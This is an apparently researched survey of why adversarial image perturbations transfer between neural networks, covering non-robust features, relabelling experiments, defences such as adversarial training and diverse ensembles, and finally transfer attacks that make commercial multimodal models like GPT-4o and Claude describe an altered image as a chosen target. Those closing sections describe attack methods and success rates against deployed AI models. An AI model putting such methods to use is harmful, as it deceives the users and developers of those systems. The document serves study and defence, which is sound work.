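A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a small adversarial perturbation can reverse its correlation with the correct label. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 for snowmobiles and −0.2 for dogs, and a small perturbation can shift it by 0.5. Under attack, its average agreement with the label falls from 0.2 to −0.3.

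Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simplified setting in which each class is a normal distribution. In an invented example of this kind, each image has two coordinates. Dogs average (−1, −0.1) and snowmobiles average (1, 0.1), with standard deviations of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.05 in the second. Used alone, the first coordinate identifies the class 84% of the time and the second 98%. The best possible classifier weights each coordinate by the difference in means divided by the variance, so it gives the second coordinate 40 times the weight of the first.

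An average dog then scores −5. Adding 0.2 to the second coordinate raises the score to 3, which means "snowmobile". A person who can see only the first coordinate still sees an ordinary dog, but in this example an image at the new point is about 400 times as likely to be a snowmobile as a dog. Any network that has learned these data well will therefore change its answer, so the attack transfers between two such networks even though neither has made an error in learning.

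Adversarial training in such a world provably makes the classifier behave as though narrow coordinates like the second were more spread out. The classifier therefore relies on them less and may lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

### Training a network on wrong labels

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly.

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
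2. Perturb the photograph slightly so that an ordinary source model classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels.
6. Test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the perturbations only exploited errors in the source model, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. The table gives its percentage accuracy on ordinary photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

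| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, target set by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the last row, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then label real dogs as cats and score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% score means that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target classes, and that the new network learned them despite the misleading shapes.

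Results from random targets have another possible explanation. An altered dog image may contain a faint trace of a visible cat feature, and with random labels, the other visible features don't consistently contradict it. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed rule is therefore the better test, because the visible features in that training set point to the wrong class.

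In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to create altered photographs under the fixed rule, then trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these photographs were also the ones whose normally trained versions were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. One would expect this if transfer depends on models learning the same non-robust features. However, five architectures is a small sample, and designs that resemble ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

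In a separate experiment, researchers built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy even under attack. When the researchers used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends at least partly on the features in the training images, not only on how the network learns.

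### Adversarial images that don't transfer

Some adversarial examples exploit errors in a classifier and don't reflect any property of the data. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs examples of this kind. They fool the source model but not another network with the same architecture and training data. A new network trained on them with the target labels doesn't learn to classify ordinary photographs.

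Ilyas and colleagues accept this counterexample and say that their results don't rule out other causes of vulnerability. The counterexample also strengthens their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. The gradient attack in the three-coordinate example was of this type, since it exploited a coordinate unrelated to the class.

Neither experiment measures what proportion of real attacks work in each way. A single perturbation can contain both kinds of pattern. Early output-layer attacks had low targeted success, which suggests that much of their perturbation consisted of patterns that only the source model responded to.

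*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares networks trained in different ways, including with labels, by matching altered copies of a photograph, and by filling in hidden parts of one. Non-robust features that were useful to networks trained in one way were not useful to networks trained in another, and attacks transferred poorly between these networks. Non-robust features may therefore depend on the training task as well as the photographs.

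TTP's success with MoCo, which was trained without labels, seems to conflict with this, but TTP also used real photographs of the target class, which may have led it to features that both kinds of network use. Nothing about attacking MoCo's own training objective would favor those features.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

If two networks share non-robust features, an adversarial image should tend to make both predict the same wrong class. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have ten classes. They used images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that the source model misclassified after it. The unseen model could then give the right answer, make the same mistake as the source model or make a different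 one.

Most errors were the same mistake. Networks that an attack fooled more often also made the same mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99, but a high correlation is expected when one quantity makes up most of the other.

Networks still made different mistakes from each other even when they had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in chance events during training, such as the order of the photographs. On STL-10, a targeted one-step attack caused pairs of these networks to make different mistakes on around 20% of the images. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes but didn't reduce the number of different ones.

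Waseda and colleagues explain both outcomes with non-robust features. A perturbed cat image might contain some patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. If one network relies more on the dog patterns and the other on the frog patterns, the first classifies the image as a dog and the second as a frog.

They tested this by creating images that pushed one network toward one random class and a second network toward another. This worked on more than 90% of images for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, so an attacker with access to both networks can easily make them disagree. They then repeated the relabelling experiment with each set of target labels. The table gives the new networks' accuracy (%) on ordinary images when the attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16.

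| Dataset | Label given to the altered images | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Class chosen for the ResNet-18 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class chosen for the VGG-16 | 10.2 | 71.0 |
| STL-10 | Class chosen for the ResNet-18 | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| STL-10 | Class chosen for the VGG-16 | 53.7 | 56.0 |

In most cases, a new network learned something about real images from either set of labels, so the same altered images contained features of two different classes. The exception is the ResNet-18's 10.2%, which is no better than guessing, although the paper counts it as above chance. The VGG-16 trained on the same images reached 71.0%, so the images did contain useful patterns. The ResNet-18 may have been unable to use them, or its training may have failed, since the same combination worked on STL-10.

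When an attack used a second source model, the two networks it fooled made the same mistake more often. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test with 5,000 images, perturbations from a ResNet-18 fooled both that network and a VGG-16 on 676 images, and the two made the same mistake on 63% of these. When the attack also used a DenseNet-121, it fooled both networks on 1,058 images, and they made the same mistake on 80% of them. The attack with two source models also failed to fool the ResNet-18 nearly five times as often, probably because it could no longer rely on features that only the ResNet-18 used.

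With ten classes, two networks would make the same mistake 11% of the time even if they chose among the wrong classes at random. Some agreement also comes from ordinary confusions, since any network is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a ship. Choosing target classes at random reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Chance agreement is much less likely on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* reports error rates, which allow a similar calculation for attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

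| Attack | Error rate (%) | Targeted success (%) | Share of errors that are the target class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, output layer | 44.7 | 3.0 | 7 |
| One layer | 90.3 | 19.4 | 21 |
| Five layers | 94.2 | 38.6 | 41 |
| Five layers plus output term | 90.9 | 57.9 | 64 |

The error rate hardly changes from the second row to the last, but the share of errors that land in the target class triples. A fuller description of the class mainly affects which mistake the unseen model makes. The momentum attack caused an error almost half the time, but in 93% of those cases the two networks did not both make the mistake the attacker had chosen.

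### How similarity between models relates to transfer

Waseda and colleagues also measured how similar pairs of networks were by comparing, for each image, the distance to each network's decision boundary along the source model's adversarial direction. The smaller the average difference between these distances, the more often the networks made the same mistake, with a correlation stronger than −0.90 in every test. However, because the distances are measured along the direction of the attack, this similarity measure is itself close to a measure of transfer.

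*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure of the distance between models' decision boundaries and found that the boundaries are close in arbitrary directions as well as adversarial ones. Tramèr's group also estimated that the adversarial directions around an image span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. But similar boundaries don't guarantee transfer. According to Waseda and colleagues, Tramèr's group trained a linear and a quadratic model on images of handwritten digits with an artificial pattern added, and could then make adversarial examples that fooled only one of the two.

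Comparing internal features shows more directly what models share. Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust source models matched the features of unseen networks better, and they report that this held for every ordinary network they tested. No ordinary network overlapped substantially with all the others. If so, two ordinary networks may each share many features with a slightly robust one but relatively few with each other. Attacks made on the slightly robust network would then transfer to both, while attacks made on one ordinary network would often fail on the other.

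*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. In its tests, attacks built on moderately robust networks transferred better to ordinary networks of other designs. This advantage shrank as the source network became more robust, as Springer and colleagues also found.

These experiments change similarity by changing how the source model learns, which also alters other things, such as how smooth its gradients are. A cleaner experiment would make one network imitate another. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) did something like this on CIFAR-10 by training a small ResNet-18 to reproduce the class probabilities of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, then using it to attack a GoogLeNet. Untargeted attacks made with the ResNet-18 succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% for attacks made with the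 two larger networks together and 93% and 91% for attacks made with each separately.

Imitating outputs was therefore enough to preserve nearly all of the transfer, but these rates are all so high that they could differ only slightly. The researchers chose not to match internal features because the two larger networks have different designs. Flattening the larger networks' probabilities gives the small network more information about how they rank the wrong classes, but it made the attacks transfer less well, which complicates the idea that closer imitation helps.

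### Whether a real class feature is a failure

If the perturbation contains real features of a snowmobile, an unseen model that detects them arguably hasn't failed. The relabelling experiment supports the claim that perturbations contain real features, since a new network can learn about real objects from perturbations alone. The Gaussian example gives the argument further support, because even the best classifier for those data changes its answer.

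Human viewers offer an independent check because they don't share a neural network's architecture or training set. If a perturbation also draws people toward the target class, it probably contains real features of that class. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports this effect in people who see an image only briefly. It also reports that perturbations made to fool many models at once transfer better and develop features that are meaningful to people. The paper describes this as a sign that the perturbations carry true information about the class.

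A human error on its own would prove little, because any added pattern makes an image harder to recognise at a glance. The relevant measure is again the human version of targeted success, which compares how often people choose the target class with how often they choose it after an equally strong perturbation not designed to produce that class.

The time limit also matters, because someone who glimpses an altered photo of a dog and says "snowmobile" would probably correct the mistake after a longer look. A classifier isn't short of time, so a human error under time pressure doesn't make the classifier's answer right. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled training sets, the altered photographs look almost identical to the originals, and the new labels look wrong.

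In such cases, the networks may share a correct association between a pattern and a class but give the pattern too much weight. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, a universal perturbation with a sea lion pattern left the photograph with almost no effect on VGG-19's scores, although the photograph was still the most visible part of the image. Someone who wants the network to label what people see would call that a failure, even if every pattern the network used does predict sea lions. Ilyas and colleagues similarly describe adversarial examples as a human-centred phenomenon, because ordinary training does not teach a network which predictive features people consider legitimate.

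The objection becomes stronger when the perturbation changes what people see. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang et al.) argues that robust classifiers associate a class with images that look like it, so an attack on a single photograph usually succeeds only if it destroys the photograph's original meaning. If a dog has to become a recognisable snowmobile before the network classifies it as one, the network's label matches what a careful viewer would see, and the transfer is no longer evidence of a shared mistake.

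## Tests on defended models and deployed systems

If attacks transfer because networks rely on the same patterns, they should transfer less to a network that has learned to rely on different ones. Some developers train such networks as a defence by changing the images they learn from. Attacking these networks therefore tests the shared-feature explanation as well as measuring their security.

### Same architecture, different training

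Naseer and colleagues tested TTP, their generator trained on images of the target class, on seven ResNet-50s trained in unusual ways. The source model is also a ResNet-50, so the seven differ from it only in training. One was trained only on stylised photographs, so it has to rely more on shape than on texture. Another was trained on both stylised and natural photographs, and a third with AugMix, which mixes randomly distorted copies of each photograph.

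The other four models were adversarially trained. Two were trained to resist changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The other two were trained to resist changes of up to 0.5 and 1 to each pixel value, on the scale where TTP's usual limit is 16.

The table gives each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, then targeted success rates, all in percent. GAP is the older generator that uses only the target's label. The last three columns show TTP with four ResNets as source models, with a budget of 32, and with both.

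| Training of the unseen ResNet-50 | Accuracy | GAP | TTP | TTP, four sources | TTP, budget 32 | TTP, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and stylised photographs | 74.59 | 76.92 | 87.40 | 92.96 | 91.27 | 94.15 |
| AugMix | 77.53 | 51.57 | 73.09 | 88.79 | 78.66 | 89.96 |
| Adversarial, length 0.1 | 74.78 | 23.41 | 45.40 | 74.95 | 75.97 | 90.42 |
| Stylised photographs only | 60.18 | 12.96 | 30.17 | 57.75 | 41.52 | 70.70 |
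| Adversarial, half a unit | 73.73 | 1.88 | 4.63 | 14.23 | 46.82 | 70.22 |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 73.16 | 0.92 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 30.94 | 58.25 |
| Adversarial, one unit | 72.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.24 | 16.35 | 34.21 |

TTP succeeds 97.02% of the time on its own source model. Adding stylised photographs to the training set gives little protection, probably because the network can still use texture in the natural photographs. TTP's success rate falls to 30.17% against a network trained only on stylised photographs, and to 4.63% and 0.56% against the two networks trained to resist per-pixel changes.

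Lost accuracy doesn't explain why some of these networks are harder to attack than others. The network trained against one-unit changes is only 4 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, while the one trained on stylised images is 16 points less accurate and far easier to attack.

Adversarial training hasn't made these networks immune to changes of this size either. It trained the last one to resist changes of one unit, so an attacker with access to its gradients and a limit of 16 units would presumably succeed. TTP's perturbations fail because they consist of patterns that an ordinary ResNet-50 responds to but this network responds to weakly or not at all. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this, because adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on non-robust features.

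Doubling the budget to 32 adds 42 points on the network adversarially trained against half-unit changes but only 11 on the stylised one. The adversarially trained network apparently still responds to many of the same patterns when they are strong enough, while the stylised network seems to respond to fewer of them even then. Using four source models instead of one adds 28 points on the stylised network and 10 on the adversarially trained one, probably because four networks together use a wider range of features, including more shapes. However, a budget of 32 is also large enough to draw recognisable parts of the target, and a network that detects those parts isn't necessarily repeating the source model's mistake.

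TTP's advantage over GAP is proportionally larger on networks that differ more from the source. TTP leads by 10 points on the network trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs, and more than doubles GAP's rate on the one trained only on stylised photographs. Images of the target class may contribute to this advantage, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. M3D did better on a stylised ResNet-50 with only a label. In a smaller test by Naseer and colleagues, the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack succeeded on 48.3% of images on an ordinary DenseNet-121, 5.0% on the stylised ResNet-50 and 0.2% on the ResNet-50 trained against one-unit changes. Its classifiers had learned each class only through one ordinary network's features.

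### Cleaned images and transformers

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before classifying the image, without changing the network. Naseer and colleagues tried JPEG compression, a version of JPEG designed for neural networks, a median blur, and NRP, a network trained to purify images. Ordinary JPEG protected least. NRP protected best at a perturbation budget of 16 but quickly failed as the budget grew, and at 32 the blur held up better. The blur also reduces accuracy on ordinary images, by 20 points for a VGG-19 and 15 for a ResNet-50, while NRP reduces it by 2 to 3 points.

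The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers newer defences and vision transformers. The table gives targeted success rates, in percent, at a budget of 16. The first three columns are undefended networks, the convolutional VGG-16 and the transformers Swin and ViT. HGD is a denoising network, and DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model, the kind that generates pictures from noise. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

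| Attack | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 71.8 | 30.5 | 8.0 | 57.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| M3D | 89.2 | 60.5 | 32.5 | 80.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 54.7 | 23.0 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| L2T | 80.5 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

TTP falls from 71.8% on VGG-16 to 8.0% on ViT, so a change of architecture can weaken transfer nearly as much as a defence does. But L2T reaches 41.5% on ViT, so one attack's poor result on a transformer is weak evidence that the transformer and the source model have little in common.

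HGD barely helps, while the other four defences stop almost all attacks. OPS, originally an untargeted attack, seems to be an exception. The benchmark lists its targeted success rates as 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, 36.3% on randomised smoothing and 39.1% on DiffPure, but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. The rates on the defended models are close to the error rates that untargeted attacks caused on the same defences. For example, the adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images under even the weakest untargeted attack, and it probably gets many of those wrong without an attack. The OPS figures may be untargeted rates entered in the wrong table, and they need to be replicated before they are treated as evidence that OPS breaks these defences.

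### Source models that match the defence

The attackers in these tests all used ordinary source models. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) varied the source model. They ran nine untargeted attacks in a study of 181 models, some defended and some not, and measured how much each attack reduced accuracy.

Attacks worked best when the source model and the unseen model were either both defended or both undefended. Against undefended models, attacks from undefended sources lowered accuracy by 49 points more than those from the best defended source on CIFAR-10, and by 25 points more on ImageNet. Against defended models, attacks from even the least effective defended source did better than those from undefended sources, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. A developer can therefore gain some security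 by not revealing whether a model is defended.

Awad and colleagues found that robust sources did better against both kinds of network. The strength of the defence may explain the difference. Fenaux and colleagues took many of their defended models from a public collection that tests ImageNet models against changes of 4 units per pixel value, twice the limit in Awad and colleagues' training. Springer and colleagues found that sources this robust share fewer features with ordinary networks.

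Fenaux and colleagues calculate that tests with only undefended source models can understate the damage to accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. TTP's 0.56% success rate was obtained with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, so a better choice of source might raise it. The size of any increase is unclear because both studies of matched sources used untargeted attacks.

### Ensembles trained to differ

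A defender can also train several networks to differ from one another and combine their predictions, so that an attack has to fool most of them at once. *TRS* (2021) derives a limit on how often a targeted attack can succeed on two networks, F and G. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

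ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on ordinary images. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the target label on an unaltered image, so it is large when both are sure that a dog isn't a snowmobile. B is the largest possible size of a gradient, and β limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes, so a smooth network has a small β. S̄ is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients for any image and label. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

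If the angle between two gradients is θ, a direction halfway between them makes an angle of θ/2 with each, and the square root equals cos(θ/2). A perturbation in that direction has its full effect on both networks when the gradients are identical, but only 71% of that effect on each when they are at right angles.

Suppose each network has an average loss of 0.1, ℓ_min is 5, B is 1 and ε is 2. With β = 0.2 and identical gradients, the bound is 100%, which rules out nothing. Gradients at right angles lower it to 25%, and also making the networks smoother (β = 0.05) lowers it to 14%. But with β = 0.4, the denominator is negative even when the gradients are at right angles, so there is no guarantee.

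This helps explain why Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks transferred well between networks whose gradients were almost at right angles. If the networks aren't smooth, gradients at a single point are a poor guide to what happens a moderate distance away. Two decision boundaries can be close together while the local gradients around them point in unrelated directions.

*TRS* derives upper and lower bounds on transfer between models. The lower bound rises as the models' gradients become more similar, and smoothness tightens both bounds. Smoothness therefore makes transfer less likely between networks with dissimilar gradients, but more certain when the gradients are similar. This is compatible with smoother source models seeming to produce better attacks.

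The training method follows from the bounds. For every pair of networks in the ensemble, it adds two penalties to the usual classification loss. One is the absolute cosine similarity of the two networks' gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. The other is the largest gradient size that a search finds near each training image, a practical substitute for β.

In the transfer test on CIFAR-10, an outside attacker used ordinary ensembles to make 18 adversarial versions of each image and succeeded if any one of them fooled the target. With a perturbation budget of about 15 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, the TRS ensemble classified more than 25% of the images correctly, compared with less than 6% for every other ensemble tested. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, TRS kept more than 85% accuracy under a much larger budget, while the runner-up, DVERGE, kept 20.2%.

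Attacks also transferred poorly between the members of the TRS ensemble and between those of DVERGE, which trains its networks to use different non-robust features. They transferred more readily within GAL, an ensemble that, like TRS, penalises similar gradients but doesn't enforce smoothness. Smoothness also mattered in an ablation where the attacker had direct access to the ensembles. Under a repeated gradient attack with a budget of about 2.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.5% with both of TRS's penalties and 0.0% without the smoothness penalty. However, DVERGE did better than TRS under a single-step attack with a budget of about 5, keeping 63.8% accuracy compared with 44.2%.

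The networks in each ensemble learned from the same labeled photographs, so networks trained on the same data can share fewer weaknesses than they usually do. DVERGE is clearer evidence than TRS for the shared-feature explanation, because it changes which non-robust features the networks use. TRS's smoothness penalty also makes each network harder to fool by itself, which would lower transfer even if the networks still relied on the same features. Neither result shows how well an attack that moves images toward a target class would work on ImageNet, where the networks have to distinguish 1,000 classes.

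### Systems that describe images in words

Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o and Claude accept an image and answer in free text. They have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker usually picks a target image and tries to make the model describe the altered image as if it were the target. The models' developers keep the weights private, so the attacker has to rely on transfer.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses one target image per attack. Its source models are several public image encoders related to CLIP. The attack repeatedly takes a random crop of the altered image and moves the crop's features toward those of the target image, which spreads details of the target across many parts of the altered image.

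The researchers measured success on 100 images in two ways. In the first, the attacked system captioned both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rated how similar the captions were. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success. In the second, people listed keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked how many matched the system's description. The researchers reviewed a fifth of these checks by hand. The table gives results in percent at a budget of 16.

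| System | Similar captions | At least one keyword | At least half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 82 | 53 | 15 |
| o1 | 94 | 83 | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 75 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 30 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 31 | 18 | 3 |

The success rate above 90% in the paper's title is correct for the OpenAI systems under the caption test. But GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least half of the keywords only 54% of the time, and all of them 13% of the time. These rates are not comparable with the targeted success rates of attacks on ImageNet networks, because a caption can mention both the original object and the target, whereas a classifier has to choose between them.

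Some keyword matches also happen by accident. On GPT-4o, AttackVLM, an older method, matched at least one keyword on 8% of images at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, but its caption success was only 1% to 2%. Because the match rate didn't change with the budget, most of those matches were probably coincidence. M-Attack's rates are far higher and fall as the budget shrinks. Its caption success on GPT-4o fell from 95% at a budget of 16 to 82% at 8 and 26% at 4. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 29% to 5% and then to 1%.

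Li and colleagues also found that matching the whole altered image to the whole target image gave the closest match on the source models but the worst transfer. Attacks on classifiers show a similar pattern.

### One target image or several

M-Attack's ablation is a limited test of how much extra information about the target helps. The full method also crops the target image at random, and using a fixed target image instead made only a marginal difference. Leaving out the crops of the altered image made most attacks fail, and using one source model instead of several reduced success by about 40%. The gains thus came mainly from making the perturbation work in many crops and on many encoders, as with the strongest label-only attacks on classifiers. But the ablation can't measure the value of a class distribution, because crops of one photograph of a snowmobile don't show what other snowmobiles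 look like.

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which matches the altered image to both the overall features of the target image and the features of its parts. The attack groups similar parts of each image into clusters, then matches the clusters using optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. The researchers report better transfer to closed systems than earlier attacks achieved. Like the statistics aligned by Gao and colleagues (2021), these clusters describe variation within one picture rather than across a class.

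*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by M-Attack's developers, comes closer to targeting a distribution. Its method, M-Attack-V2, adds a small set of images that resemble the target, found by image search or made by a generative model. The attack moves the altered image's features toward the target's and, with less weight, toward those of the added images.

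The argument for the added images compares two ways of varying the target. Heavy cropping changes the target's pixels by an average of up to α, and the encoder can amplify this by a factor of up to L, so the features may drift by as much as Lα. An added image starts within an average feature distance δ of the target and undergoes only a mild change α̃, which limits its drift to

$$L\tilde{\alpha} + \delta$$

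This is smaller than Lα if the added images are similar enough to the target. However, both expressions are upper bounds, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee less drift in practice.

M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate of the original M-Attack from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These gains can't be attributed to the added images alone, because the new version also averages gradients over several crops, reuses gradients from earlier steps and uses a different set of source models. Measuring the images' effect requires a comparison in which they have zero weight and everything else stays the same. Even that would only test images similar to one picture, which cover less variation than a class does. For example, the images closest to a photograph of a red snowmobile on a slope may all show red snowmobiles on slopes.

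Zhao and colleagues also found that a vision transformer's gradients for two crops of the same image had a cosine similarity below 0.1 once the crops overlapped by less than 80%. The patches are fixed, so even a small shift in the crop changes what each one contains. Unrelated gradients from two networks are therefore poor evidence that the networks use different features, since one network can produce almost unrelated gradients for two nearly identical views.

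Other follow-ups from 2026 change the test conditions. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests four open systems as well as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, and requires a similarity score above 0.5 for success, where M-Attack required 0.3. If the scores are comparable, an attack that scores 0.4 on every image would have a success rate of 100% under M-Attack's threshold and 0% under the newer one. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026) lets the attacker specify the target with an image, a text description or both. One version of its attack relies on transfer alone. Another first sends the system under attack a few queries and uses the answers as a guide, so its results reflect both transfer and what the attacker learned from the answers.

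### What closed systems conceal

Schaeffer and colleagues reported negative results on transfer between vision-language models in 2024, and later work has offered explanations for these results. High success rates on some commercial systems therefore don't establish that attacks generally transfer between such models.

Published results also vary in ways outsiders can't explain. In 2025, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 2026 tests, the same attack reached 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it now worked better on Anthropic's model than on OpenAI's. The companies may have changed their image encoders, image resizing, or training data, and one may have trained its model on attacked images. The source models and scoring may also have differed between the two studies.

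The most important unknown is how closely a commercial system's image encoder resembles the attacker's source models. M-Attack's source models are all CLIP models. If a commercial system uses an encoder derived from CLIP, or one trained on many of the same captioned images, attacking it may be more like attacking a copy of the source model than transferring between independent models. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models such as o1 are no safer than other models because they reason only in text and may share their vision components with the others. This is plausible, but no one can check it unless the companies disclose the components. If they do share components, success on GPT-4o and on o1 counts as one piece of evidence about shared features instead of two.

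Open systems are better than closed ones for testing why an attack transfers, because researchers can look up which encoder each system uses and, in some cases, its training data. LLaVA-1.5, one of the open systems in the 2026 tests, uses a CLIP encoder. Running the same attack on systems whose encoders are related and unrelated to the model used to craft it would show how much of its success depends on that relationship, which success rates on closed systems cannot show.
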